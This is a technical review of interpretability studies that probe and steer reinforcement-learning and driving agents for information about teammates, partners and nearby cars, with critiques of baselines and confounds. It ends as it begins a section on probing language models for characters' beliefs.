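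Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer loses some information about teammates because it is closer to the choice of action. A similar concern motivates *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which trains agents to predict their teammates' motion and rewards from their own hidden state. Without that extra task, an agent might not retain information about teammates that has no direct effect on its reward.

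### What "intention" means here

The 2022 version defines an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark, but the probes predict where an agent ends up. Suppose an agent heads for landmark 1, finds a teammate there and goes to landmark 2 instead. Its label is "landmark 2" for the whole episode, even while it is heading for landmark 1. A probe that correctly tracked the change of plan would be scored as wrong on those early steps. The agents also have no memory, so they choose each action from what they currently observe and cannot store a plan from one step to the next.

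A peer reviewer objected that "intention" means something different in multi-agent research and recommended new wording. Matiisen and colleagues kept the word and added their definition. By contrast, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define the intention behind an action by the agent's reasons for choosing it, which can't be determined from an end state alone. The looser usage persists. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses labels from the simulated environment to train a network to predict partners' "intentions", such as picking up an onion.

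Some labels avoid the problem because the experimenter fixes them in advance. For example, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) decodes partners' abilities. For end states, "prediction" is a safer word than "intention". *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "prediction" to describe what its probes look for about surrounding vehicles.

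### How much the positions give away

The probes on the observations did badly, which might suggest that the agents had inferred something beyond what they could see. But a linear probe on these observations is a poor floor, because it can't even work out which landmark is closest to a teammate. If the teammate is at p and two landmarks are at l₁ and l₂, the teammate is closer to l₁ when

2p · (l₂ − l₁) < |l₂|² − |l₁|²

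Both sides involve products or squares of the observed coordinates, while a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. Matiisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. No agent has moved at the first step, so there is no behaviour to infer anything from, and they suggest that the above-chance accuracy at that step may reflect an assumption that each agent goes to the closest landmark.

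Combinations of units in the first hidden layer can approximate distances, because each unit computes a weighted sum of the observations and replaces negative results with zero. Even a layer with random weights would probably make the closest landmark easier to decode than the raw coordinates do. The researchers conclude that the agents learned a transformation that makes teammates' targets more explicit, but they don't report probing an untrained network of the same size, which they would need to do to show that training was responsible.

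A more informative baseline would be the accuracy of a rule that names the landmark closest to the teammate. The paper doesn't report this either, but it should be nearly 100% by the last step, because the label is the landmark that the teammate is covering. The probes' highest accuracy is below that.

Chance is also too low a baseline for a different reason. If the three agents always end up on different landmarks, knowing one agent's target leaves only two options for each teammate. A probe that picked up only the agent's own target could then predict a teammate's target with 50% accuracy. A probe that scores 70% closes 55% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, but only 40% of the gap from this 50% baseline. The baseline would differ somewhat in practice, since agents sometimes went to the same landmark. *Probing the Probes* (2025) demonstrates the general risk. Its linear probes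 often classified a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that were only correlated with it.

Matiisen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that accuracy never reached 100% because an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate will take each of the others. If so, the probes' labels described the task from an observer's point of view and included details the agent didn't need. A probe for whether a teammate will take the landmark the agent is heading for might have revealed more, much as Othello-GPT's board was easier to decode relative to the player about to move.

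### Partners that never change their target

To test how well the agents adapted, the researchers paired each one with two agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks. They called these "Sheldon" agents, after a character in *The Big Bang Theory* who insists on sitting in the same spot. The trained agent only had to cover the remaining landmark.

The table shows one run with ordinary MADDPG. In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent took that landmark when its team of training partners covered all three. The second is how often the team succeeded when fixed partners left only that landmark free.

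| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

In this run, Agent 3 and its training partners covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Agent 3 succeeded more often than that when its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed when it wasn't. Its success in training therefore depended more on a fixed division of landmarks than on working out where its partners were going.

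The researchers tried three changes to training. One used a single shared network for all three agents. Another, the scheme behind the main probe results, shuffled the order of the agents in each episode, so that an agent couldn't rely on the teammate in a given input slot always behaving the same way. The last was a suggestion from Lowe and colleagues, an ensemble of several networks for each agent, with one picked at random per episode. These are the average success rates, with standard deviations:

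| Training | With training partners | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MADDPG | 55.2% ± 9.8 | 31.0% ± 29.9 |
| Shared network | 32.8% ± 7.7 | 38.0% ± 5.3 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% ± 7.6 | 40.4% ± 5.5 |
| Ensemble | 60.8% ± 4.8 | 29.5% ± 32.4 |

Shuffling improved results with fixed partners (p = 0.044) and made them much more consistent. Ensembles still developed favourite landmarks, which explains the wide spread in their results. Even 40.4% is a modest success rate, since an agent that ignored its partners, picked a landmark at random and always reached it would succeed a third of the time. Real agents sometimes miss, so the shuffled agents were probably adapting somewhat more than this comparison implies.

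### Whether the agents use the information

Neither version of the study altered a hidden layer. The probes therefore show that teammates' final landmarks are partly decodable, but not that this information affects where an agent goes. The shuffled agents' results with fixed partners suggest that they respond to their teammates in some way, but reacting to teammates' positions would be enough to produce these results. Aru and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, later listed this task among those that agents might solve with a shortcut based on the initial layout of agents and landmarks. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the documentation for a current version of the environment, notes that agents can generally solve it by greedily covering landmarks near them, even when they observe only some of the others.

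Researchers could test this directly by taking an agent heading for landmark 1 and changing its first layer along the probe's direction, so that the probe predicts a teammate will take landmark 1. If the agent uses that information, it should turn towards another landmark. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments of this kind on language models, in which only some probes found features that the model used.

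*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post by calvinkcao, describes a similar experiment with two agents that had memory and had to reach separate goals through three corridors. Each agent knew only its own goal. A probe's macro F1 score for predicting the partner's goal, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.34, about chance, to 0.90 by step five. Adding the probe's direction to the agent's activations slightly changed its next action but not its longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random one.

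The blogger's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal may not be the one the agent's later layers use. The agent may instead spread the information over many dimensions. The probe may also have mostly detected the partner's movement towards a corridor, which the agent could see by then. The blogger identifies the two agents' shared network weights as a further confound. Steering also failed in *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, a forum post about an agent's own goals, where the observations often made the best next action obvious. Changing the agent's weights worked better there than adding the probes' directions to its activations.

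## Overcooked agents and the abilities of their partners

Mon-Williams and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied agents that make soup with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked-AI, a research version of the cooking game. They probed the agents for how fast a partner works, which the researchers could set, rather than for where the partner ends up. They wanted to know whether an agent trained only to deliver soup would learn to encode its partner's speed, and whether that depended on what the agent could do about it.

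### The kitchen and the partners

The kitchens are no larger than 5 by 5 tiles. One subtask is putting ingredients into a pot, and the other is serving, which means picking up a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. Both players receive the same reward for each soup.

Each partner consists of two pretrained networks, one per subtask, that no longer learn. Partners differ only in two delays, v₁ for ingredients and v₂ for serving, which set how many time steps the partner waits between actions. A partner with v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 10 can handle ingredients at every step but is very slow to serve. The researchers drew both delays from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing, so most test combinations were new to the agent.

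The agent has one unusual action, which sets its partner's subtask. With the partner just described, it should assign ingredients and do the serving itself. With a partner whose delays are 10 and 0, it should do the opposite. A single view of the kitchen doesn't reveal the delays, since a partner standing still could be fast or slow. The agent has to watch for a while and remember what it saw.

Its memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a hidden state of 128 numbers from each step to the next:

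h_t = GRU(o_t, h_(t−1))

Here o_t is the current view of the kitchen, and the agent chooses its action from h_t. It trained for 15 million steps on a reward for soup, plus a bonus for useful cooking actions, which shrank to zero over the first 5 million steps. Unlike ToMnet, it had no component for modelling others and received no reward for predicting them.

Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agent a delay of 2 on both subtasks because faster agents learned to play the same way with every partner, while slower ones struggled to learn the game.

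A delay describes the partner's ability rather than its beliefs or goals. The partner's current subtask is the closest thing it has to a goal, and the agent already knows the subtask because the agent chose it. In ToMnet's terms, speed is a lasting trait that belongs in the character embedding, since it doesn't depend on what the partner has seen.

### What the agents encoded

The researchers compared the full agent with three others, each of which lacked one thing:

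| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Assigns subtasks | Accuracy of probes for speed | Soup delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | varied | yes | highest | most |
| Single-partner | yes | one | yes | middle | less |
| Non-influential | yes | varied | no | lowest | not compared |
| Memoryless | no | varied | yes | not probed | less |

The full agent also assigned subtasks more sensibly than the single-partner and memoryless agents. The faster a partner was with ingredients relative to other subtasks, the more time that partner spent on ingredients, and this correlation was strongest with the full agent.

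For the probes, each agent with memory played 46 partners in each of five kitchens, from 20 random starting states per partner. The researchers averaged the hidden state from the start of the episode up to step t and trained a linear probe to predict one of the partner's two delays. They used 16 of each partner's 20 episodes for training and the other four for testing, or 736 training and 184 test episodes per kitchen.

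At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, because the partner hadn't done anything yet. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, most for the full agent and least for the non-influential one. (The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers.) The non-influential agent had trained with the full variety of partners, yet its hidden state revealed less about their speeds than that of an agent trained with only one partner.

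Random numbers are a very weak baseline. Counting the steps between the partner's recorded moves would give its delays almost exactly, so the probes can't have found anything that couldn't be worked out from the agent's past inputs. For an agent with memory, a more informative baseline is its current input, which contains little information about speed, so the network must have carried forward whatever its hidden state contains about speed. But even a GRU with random weights would carry forward some trace of past views, and the researchers don't report probing one. The differences between the trained agents are therefore better evidence than the accuracy for any one of them.

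Those differences may also be confounded by the subtask the full agent assigns. The agent chooses the assignment from its hidden state, so that state probably reflects the choice. Since the agent tends to give partners the subtask they are faster at, a probe could be partly detecting the assignment rather than the partner's speeds. Testing the probe on moments when the agent had assigned the same subtask to fast and slow partners would help separate the two.

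The data split also makes the probing task easier. Every partner in the test episodes also appeared in the training episodes, so a probe could do well by recognising 46 particular partners without finding a general scale of speed. Holding out some partners altogether would rule this out. There were also few networks, despite the thousands of episodes. For each kitchen, the researchers trained five copies of an agent and kept the one with the highest reward, so the results give little information about how much the encoding varies between training runs.

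### Swapping the partner midway

A hidden state that encodes a partner's speed should change when a new partner takes over. To test this, the researchers trained an agent in 600-step episodes. In half of them, a new partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, the switch always came at step 300, when a partner that was fast with ingredients but slow to serve was replaced by one with the opposite strengths. The agent kept its memory across the switch.

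Soup production dropped after the swap and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned ingredients to the first partner and serving to the second. In a two-dimensional map of the agent's hidden states, the states from before the swap roughly matched those from episodes spent entirely with a partner like the first. After the swap, they moved towards those from episodes with a partner like the second.

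So the agent revises its early impressions. It may not have detected that it had a new partner, though, since a running estimate of how quickly each subtask has recently been getting done would produce the same recovery. The map also doesn't distinguish changes in the hidden states that reflect the partner's speed from those that reflect the agent's new assignments.

### An agent that can't see its partner

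In another experiment, the agent could observe only its own position, the direction it was facing and whatever it was holding, not its partner or the rest of the kitchen. Its partners worked only on ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random instead of following their trained policy. The six test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

The blind agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The gap between the two agents with memory is more informative than the memoryless agent's low score, because an agent that sees only its own square and remembers nothing would struggle with any partner.

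A blind agent can still pick up indirect evidence. If it takes a bowl to the pot and gets soup, somebody has probably been adding ingredients. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the agents developed internal representations of their partners, but their evidence is the number of soups. They don't report probing the blind agents' hidden states. The test partners were also either nearly perfect or nearly useless, so the agents would have needed only a rough sense of whether their partner was helping.

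This experiment also complicates the claim that influence is what matters, because a partner's ability can evidently matter to an agent that cannot direct what the partner does. The agent had no second subtask to assign, so it could adapt only by changing its own work, such as by preparing more ingredients when its partner was erratic.

### Why influence might matter

The researchers' explanation is that the full agent needs to know its partner's speeds and the non-influential agent mostly doesn't. One way to make this precise is the value of information, which is how much more reward an agent could expect if it knew a fact:

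value = E_v[max_a R(a, v)] − max_a E_v[R(a, v)]

Here v is the partner's pair of delays, a is the agent's plan and R is the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the partners are faster with ingredients and half are faster at serving. The team delivers 12 soups when the partner does its faster subtask and 4 when it does its slower one. An agent that knows the partner's speeds averages 12 soups and one that has to guess averages 8, so knowing the speeds is worth 4 soups. But if the game picks the partner's subtask, the agent's best plan may be to do the other subtask whoever the partner is. In that case, knowing the speeds is worth nothing, and training doesn't reward the network for tracking them.

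Evidence from other tasks fits this explanation. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks on maze and mountain navigation tasks with added irrelevant variables. As training went on, the networks' hidden states carried more information about the unobserved variables relevant to the task and less about the irrelevant ones. These tasks involved no other agents, but the same process could explain why the non-influential agent did worse than the single-partner agent. The non-influential agent may have learned to filter out differences between partners, whereas the single-partner agent never encountered any.

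Ordinary Overcooked doesn't seem to reward memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative tasks. Memory didn't significantly improve results in any of the five layouts of the original game or the 11 layouts of a newer version that hides some information, though it did help in a version of the landmark task. These agents had trained together, so they had no unfamiliar partner to figure out. Mon-Williams and colleagues had to add varied partners and the ability to assign subtasks to make remembering a partner's speed worthwhile. The agents' actions in all 37 tasks still depended partly on their history, so agents evidently retain some information that doesn't improve their results.

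A rival explanation is that influence makes a partner's speed easier to notice. The full agent can switch its partner between subtasks at any time and see how fast the partner is at each. The non-influential agent can't control which subtask its partner does. The researchers switched that subtask halfway through so that the agent could observe both, but until then it had no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the other one. Its hidden state might contain less information about speed simply because its inputs did.

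The idea that an agent can learn about others by influencing them is well established. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes several methods for choosing actions partly for what they will reveal about another agent. A recent example is *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026). Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so a robot that watches someone mix batter can't tell which they are making. The robot in this study instead plans its actions to create situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the baseline methods.

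The single-partner agent's result favours this rival explanation. That agent trained with only one partner, so it had no reason to tell partners apart, and knowing its partner's speed was no more useful to it than to the non-influential agent. Yet its hidden state contained more information about speed than the non-influential agent's did, perhaps because it could assign both subtasks and so had more evidence of how fast its partner was.

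However, a network can learn to track partners it can't influence. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), four agents each chose an action and predicted what the others would choose, sharing a reward for correct predictions. When all four trained together, they settled into habits so predictable that even agents with no inputs scored about 9, compared with 10 for agents that had inputs and memory. When the researchers replaced two of the four with fixed partners, every type of agent dropped below 5. The researchers then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. The new agents couldn't influence these partners but needed to predict them to earn the reward. Agents with memory learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle, agents without memory did worse,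 and agents with no inputs failed.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The Overcooked comparison changed both how useful a partner's speed was and how visible it was, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An easy test would be to run the same recorded episodes through both trained networks and probe them again. A better one would be to train a non-influential agent with partners that switch subtasks on schedules copied from the full agent's games. If the partners' speeds were still harder to decode from the non-influential agent's hidden state, visibility would be an unlikely explanation.

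The two delays define a partner for an observer, but an agent working with that partner has a reason to encode them only if they affect what it should do, and perhaps only to the extent that they do. To decide who should serve, the agent mainly needs to know which subtask its partner is faster at. It may not need both of the numbers that the probes tried to recover, much as an agent covering landmarks may need to know only whether its own landmark will be free.

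### Predicting a partner's next move

A later study varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a set of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, saving copies of each from early, middle and late in its training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with these partners, good and bad. It couldn't assign subtasks, but it had a second training objective, which was to predict the next state of the game:

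L = −log p(s_(t+1) | z_t, a_t)

Here z_t is the agent's summary of the episode so far, a_t is its own action and s_(t+1) is the next state. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner's move.

The researchers compared the partner's position in the predicted state with its current position to see whether the agent expected the partner to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. These predictions were well above chance for AI partners and above chance for human players, and they were more accurate for people who played better. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because the current view alone contains a lot of information about the next move. For example, a partner carrying an onion towards a pot will probably keep going. A predictor with no memory would have been a better baseline.

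The summary z also contained information about the partner's skill. In the example the researchers show, a linear classifier could predict from z whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and its accuracy improved over the episode. The same analysis failed on a second agent, which was trained only with copies of itself and without the prediction objective. It isn't clear which of these two differences mattered. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the players it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose.

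Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent behaves differently with partners of different skill when the state of the game is the same. They measured this with the mutual information between the agent's action A and the partner's stage Z in a given state s:

I(A; Z | s) = ⅓ Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s))

In this formula, π(a | s, z) is how often the agent takes each action with partners at stage z, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. The result is zero if the partner's stage makes no difference. It was significantly higher than in shuffled data for all eight agents in all five standard kitchens.

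In one state, for example, the upper pot has two of the three onions it needs and the nearer pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot. The researchers say this is because it expects the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to complete the soup in the upper pot itself. Because the current state is the same in both cases, the difference presumably comes from the agent's memory. But that memory could also reflect other things that vary with the partner's skill, such as how many soups the team has delivered.

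### Neither study edited the hidden state

Mon-Williams and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both show that agents encode something about their partners and adapt to them, but neither group changed an agent's hidden state to see whether its behaviour would change. As a step towards such a test, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could start an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner and check whether it adapts faster than an agent without it.

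A more specific test would give the agent a hidden state copied from an episode with a different partner. If the current partner is slow with ingredients and the copied state comes from an episode with a fast one, the agent should at first assign ingredients to its partner and then correct itself. Copying only the part along the probe's direction would be less likely to disrupt information about the pots and the agent's recent actions.

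calvinkcao's blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* gives an example of how hard such disruption is to interpret. The blogger took an existing Overcooked agent with a GRU and added a probe's direction for "dish" to its activations. The team's score fell by 20 points, but the blogger couldn't tell why, because the direction didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it. An intervention on a partner's speed would have a clearer expected result, since it should change which subtask the agent assigns and leave its ability to cook intact.

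## Driving policies and the movements of nearby cars

A driver constantly has to predict where other cars will go. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Hyeonchang Jeon and colleagues looked for such predictions inside three networks. They also edited the activations, which the Overcooked studies did not do, to see whether correcting a network's prediction about another car would change its plan for its own car.

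### Three networks and one set of recordings

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy recorded drivers. The researchers' version is a transformer with 1.4 million parameters that receives the last five time steps (half a second) and outputs its car's next movement. Their reinforcement-learning policy is about the same size but receives only the current time step. It follows the method in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). Copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulator, and each car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

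The other network is a trajectory model that Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SMART*. It divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every road user, much as a language model predicts the next token. Because it is trained to predict other cars' movements, SMART is closer to an observer than the two policies are, since they participate in traffic and are trained only to choose their own actions.

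All three use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It contains more than 570 hours of traffic from six US cities, recorded at ten time steps per second. Ettinger and colleagues searched for merges, turns and other interactions because cars usually drive straight at a constant speed. For the two policies, Jeon's group kept about 90,000 nine-second scenes without traffic lights or overpasses.

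### What the probes gain over the raw input

The linear probes predict which cell of a grid a nearby car will occupy in 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. The 8-by-8 grid extends 50 metres in each direction from the policy's car, so each cell is 12.5 metres square. The probes are scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each cell and then averages over the cells, so a probe that predicts only the most common cells scores poorly.

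The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input and reported the difference:

gain = F1(activations) − F1(raw input)

The F1 scores alone would be misleading because the networks receive different inputs, and because traffic driven by the reinforcement-learning policy was easier to predict even from the raw input. Subtracting the raw-input score removes some of that advantage, just as Garg's measure subtracts a floor. These are the gains for the two policies:

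| Policy and training scenes | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
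| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 |

With behaviour cloning, the one-second gain and the quality of the driving both rose until about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. The gain was smaller for predictions further ahead. SMART's one-second gain was similar to that of behaviour cloning with 80,000 scenes, but its gain held steady or rose slightly for predictions up to four seconds ahead, as one would expect from a network trained to forecast traffic.

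The researchers write that the reinforcement-learning policy largely keeps its gain at longer horizons. This is true for the smaller datasets, but with 10,000 scenes the gain at three and four seconds almost disappears. Driving still improved between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, with the share of cars reaching their goal rising from 87.5% to 98.9% and the rate of collisions with other vehicles falling from 6.0% to 2.3%. Better driving evidently didn't require more decodable information about where other cars would be in four seconds.

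All of these gains are small. For behaviour cloning, the probes' F1 scores stayed below 0.10 for other cars, while probes for the policy's own future position scored above 0.50. An earlier workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, studied only behaviour cloning and found the same contrast, with scores below 0.20 for other cars.

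The floor also looks too low. If the behaviour-cloning probe scored below 0.10 with a gain of 0.070, the raw-input probe scored below 0.03, and guessing at random among 64 cells scores up to about 0.016. Yet a linear classifier should be able to work out which cell a car is in from its coordinates p, by giving each cell with centre c the score

2c · p − |c|²

The nearest centre gets the highest score. With positions from several time steps, the classifier could also project the car's motion forward. A better baseline would be a rule that assumes each car keeps its current velocity, but the researchers don't report one. Over eight seconds, this rule missed by 11 metres on average in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, which were weighted towards cars that turn or change speed. It should do much better over one second, and might well beat the probes.

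As the datasets grew, the researchers also gave the probes more examples and up to 30 times as many training steps, and they probed only the best network at each dataset size. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the probes or from chance differences between networks.

The gains also varied across cars. For behaviour cloning with 80,000 scenes, the one-second gain in accuracy was 11.5 percentage points for cars going straight, 8.3 for turning cars and 5.2 for reversing cars. With more data, the probes' advantage over the raw input became larger for cars that would be close to the policy's car a second later. Among those nearby cars, however, the advantage wasn't clearly larger for those approaching than for those moving away.

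### Worse driving on an empty road

The researchers removed random shares of the other vehicles from 10,000 unseen scenes to test whether the policies drove better with fewer cars around. With all the other vehicles gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, whereas a policy that responds sensibly to other cars should find an empty road easier. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data.

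The researchers conclude that the policies rely partly and spuriously on other vehicles, probably because the training scenes nearly always contain several. In one example, the policy's car crashed both with and without traffic, but its decoded plan returned to the route only when other vehicles were present. This shows that the presence of other cars affects the policy, but not that it uses predictions of where they will go. The policy may use the cars as markers of where the road runs, or an empty scene may be too unfamiliar.

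Forecasting models have a similar weakness. *CausalAgents* (2022) reports that most leading models' forecasts changed when the researchers deleted vehicles that people had judged irrelevant to the driver. The forecast error usually changed by no more than 0.1 metres, but sometimes by as much as 8 metres. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that several cars can matter together even if none matters alone, so some of those changes may have been correct. This objection is weaker for an empty road, where staying on the road and reaching the goal should be no harder than with other cars present.

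### Predicting a collision too late

Average scores include many cars that pose no danger, so the researchers looked separately at collisions. For each cell of the grid, they compared the probability that the probe gave it shortly before a collision, w, with its average over whole episodes, a:

change = (w − a) / a

If a policy anticipated the collision, the probability should rise around the other car several seconds ahead. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the probability stayed low and scattered until the last ten time steps, when it became concentrated near the policy's own car. Those ten steps last one second, which is too short to avoid most crashes. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data to show.

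This is suggestive, but the sample contains only crashes. If early predictions usually prevent crashes, the sample leaves out the cases where they did, and even a policy that nearly always predicts well would seem to predict late. A comparison with near misses would show whether early prediction helps prevent crashes. The late signal may also involve little prediction, because a car about to hit the policy's car is already close to it, and this analysis, unlike the gain scores, doesn't subtract what can be predicted from the raw input alone.

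### Correcting the prediction inside the network

The researchers then tested whether a better prediction would lead to a better plan. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a nearby car. An early layer of the network has a separate vector of 128 numbers, g, for that car.
2. Choose the cells where the network should predict the car will be in 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. For each of these, the trained probe has a weight vector w_s, which points in the direction of that prediction.
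3. Add the average of the four weight vectors to the car's vector, scaled by a strength α: g′ = g + (α/4) Σ_s w_s
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations.
5. Use another probe, trained on the policy's own future positions, to decode its plan from a later layer, and compare this with the plan before the change.

In "recovery" cases, the network had mispredicted the other car, and the researchers substituted the correct positions. In "adaptiveness" cases, they gave the car a different path, often one that crossed the policy's own, to see whether the plan would adjust. For SMART, which has no car of its own, they treated one vehicle as the policy's car and its nearest neighbour as the other. The table shows how often the plan changed as intended:

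| | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |

Correcting a wrong prediction worked in 20 of 34 cases. In the adaptiveness cases, the behaviour-cloning policy changed its route in 20 of 23 attempts but sped up in only 4 of 15.

These are all changes in decoded plans. The researchers never let a car drive on with altered activations, so they can't compare collision rates with and without the correction. The collisions they describe as reduced are "in the internal representations", where two decoded paths overlap on a coarse grid. The two policies output only a next action, not a plan, and the researchers don't report whether that action changed.

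Changing a driving model's plan may not change how the car drives in the expected way. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a test on ORION, a driving model that writes out its reasoning. Inserting reasoning that called for acceleration lengthened the planned path, but when the car followed the altered plans in simulation, it drove slightly slower, at 6.35 rather than 6.45 metres per second. Small effects at each step had accumulated over the drive.

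The success rates also need a control. In a few examples, the researchers gave the other car a random path. Sometimes the plan stayed the same and sometimes it became incoherent, but they don't report how often each happened. This makes it hard to know how much of the 59% success rate for corrections comes from the content of the prediction and how much from disturbing the network. Steering has often had weak effects in games, so a comparison with random directions of the same size would be particularly useful. Steering could also use differences between hidden states instead of probe weights, as *Words in Motion* (2024) does for motion-forecasting networks.

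Some later layers probably use information about where the other car will be. The most convincing evidence comes from the cases in which a plan swerved to avoid that car. If the edit had merely leaked the chosen cell into the policy's own plan, the plan should have moved towards that cell.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, came closer to measuring the effect on safety. They prevented at-fault collisions in simulation by editing features inside a network that both predicts scenes and plans actions. But they did so in only two scenes, which they selected from the data used to fit their method. They chose the features because they matched things such as cars, roads and traffic lights, not predictions of what other drivers would do.

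### From a predicted position to a goal

The position probe decodes where a car is expected to be in two seconds, not what its driver wants. One driver may be waiting for a gap to turn left, and another in the same place may be waiting to park. The correct prediction for both is that the car will stay where it is, so the probe would give them the same label. It would give different labels to two drivers with the same destination if one of them had to brake.

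The goal that the simulator assigns to each car is a better label. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal as the last position in the car's recorded trajectory. For recorded human drivers, that position is only where the recording stopped, but cars driven by the reinforcement-learning policy are rewarded for reaching it, so for them it is a real goal. In Cornelisse and colleagues' version, the network receives the car's own goal but only the position, speed, orientation and size of neighbouring cars, so it isn't given a neighbour's goal but might infer it.

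Researchers would first have to check that the goal is hidden from the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* lists the relative goal coordinates of surrounding vehicles among the inputs, but not their current positions. This may be a labelling mistake, given the recipe the policy follows. If it isn't, each network received its neighbours' destinations directly, and a goal probe would only have to copy them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), for example, recovered a planner's own route intent from its features with 98.3% accuracy, but that intent was one of the planner's inputs.

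If the goals are hidden, the reinforcement-learning policy has the same limitation as the landmark agents, which also had no memory. A probe could recover a car's goal only to the extent that the car's current position, speed and orientation reveal it, for example because the car is already in a turning lane. The baseline would have to include all of these features, and the probe might not do much better than it. A network that receives several seconds of history would be a better candidate, since it could detect that a car has been slowing down before a junction.

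The most informative test cases would be those in which cars move alike but have different goals, such as cars that are all waiting at a junction but will leave it in different directions. Ettinger and colleagues describe a case where this matters, in which a car pulls out onto a street only once it is clear that an oncoming car intends to slow down and turn off. An intervention could change the oncoming car's decoded goal from "continue" to "turn off" without changing its decoded position in the next second. If the policy uses the goal, the car it controls should then pull out earlier in the simulator.

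## Linear probes for characters' false beliefs in language models

The writer of a story decides what each character believes, so those beliefs are known, unlike a driver's goals, which nobody records. A language model that reads the story observes events that a character missed. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) asked whether such a model keeps a character's beliefs separate from the facts.

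Their stories come from BigToM, a test that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. In the true-belief version Noor sees the swap, and in the false-belief version she doesn't.

### One statement, two labels

Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a short statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They gave the model both without instructions and saved the output of every attention head at the last token. Each pair of story and statement has two labels: whether the statement is true for an all-knowing reader, and whether it is true as far as Noor knows.

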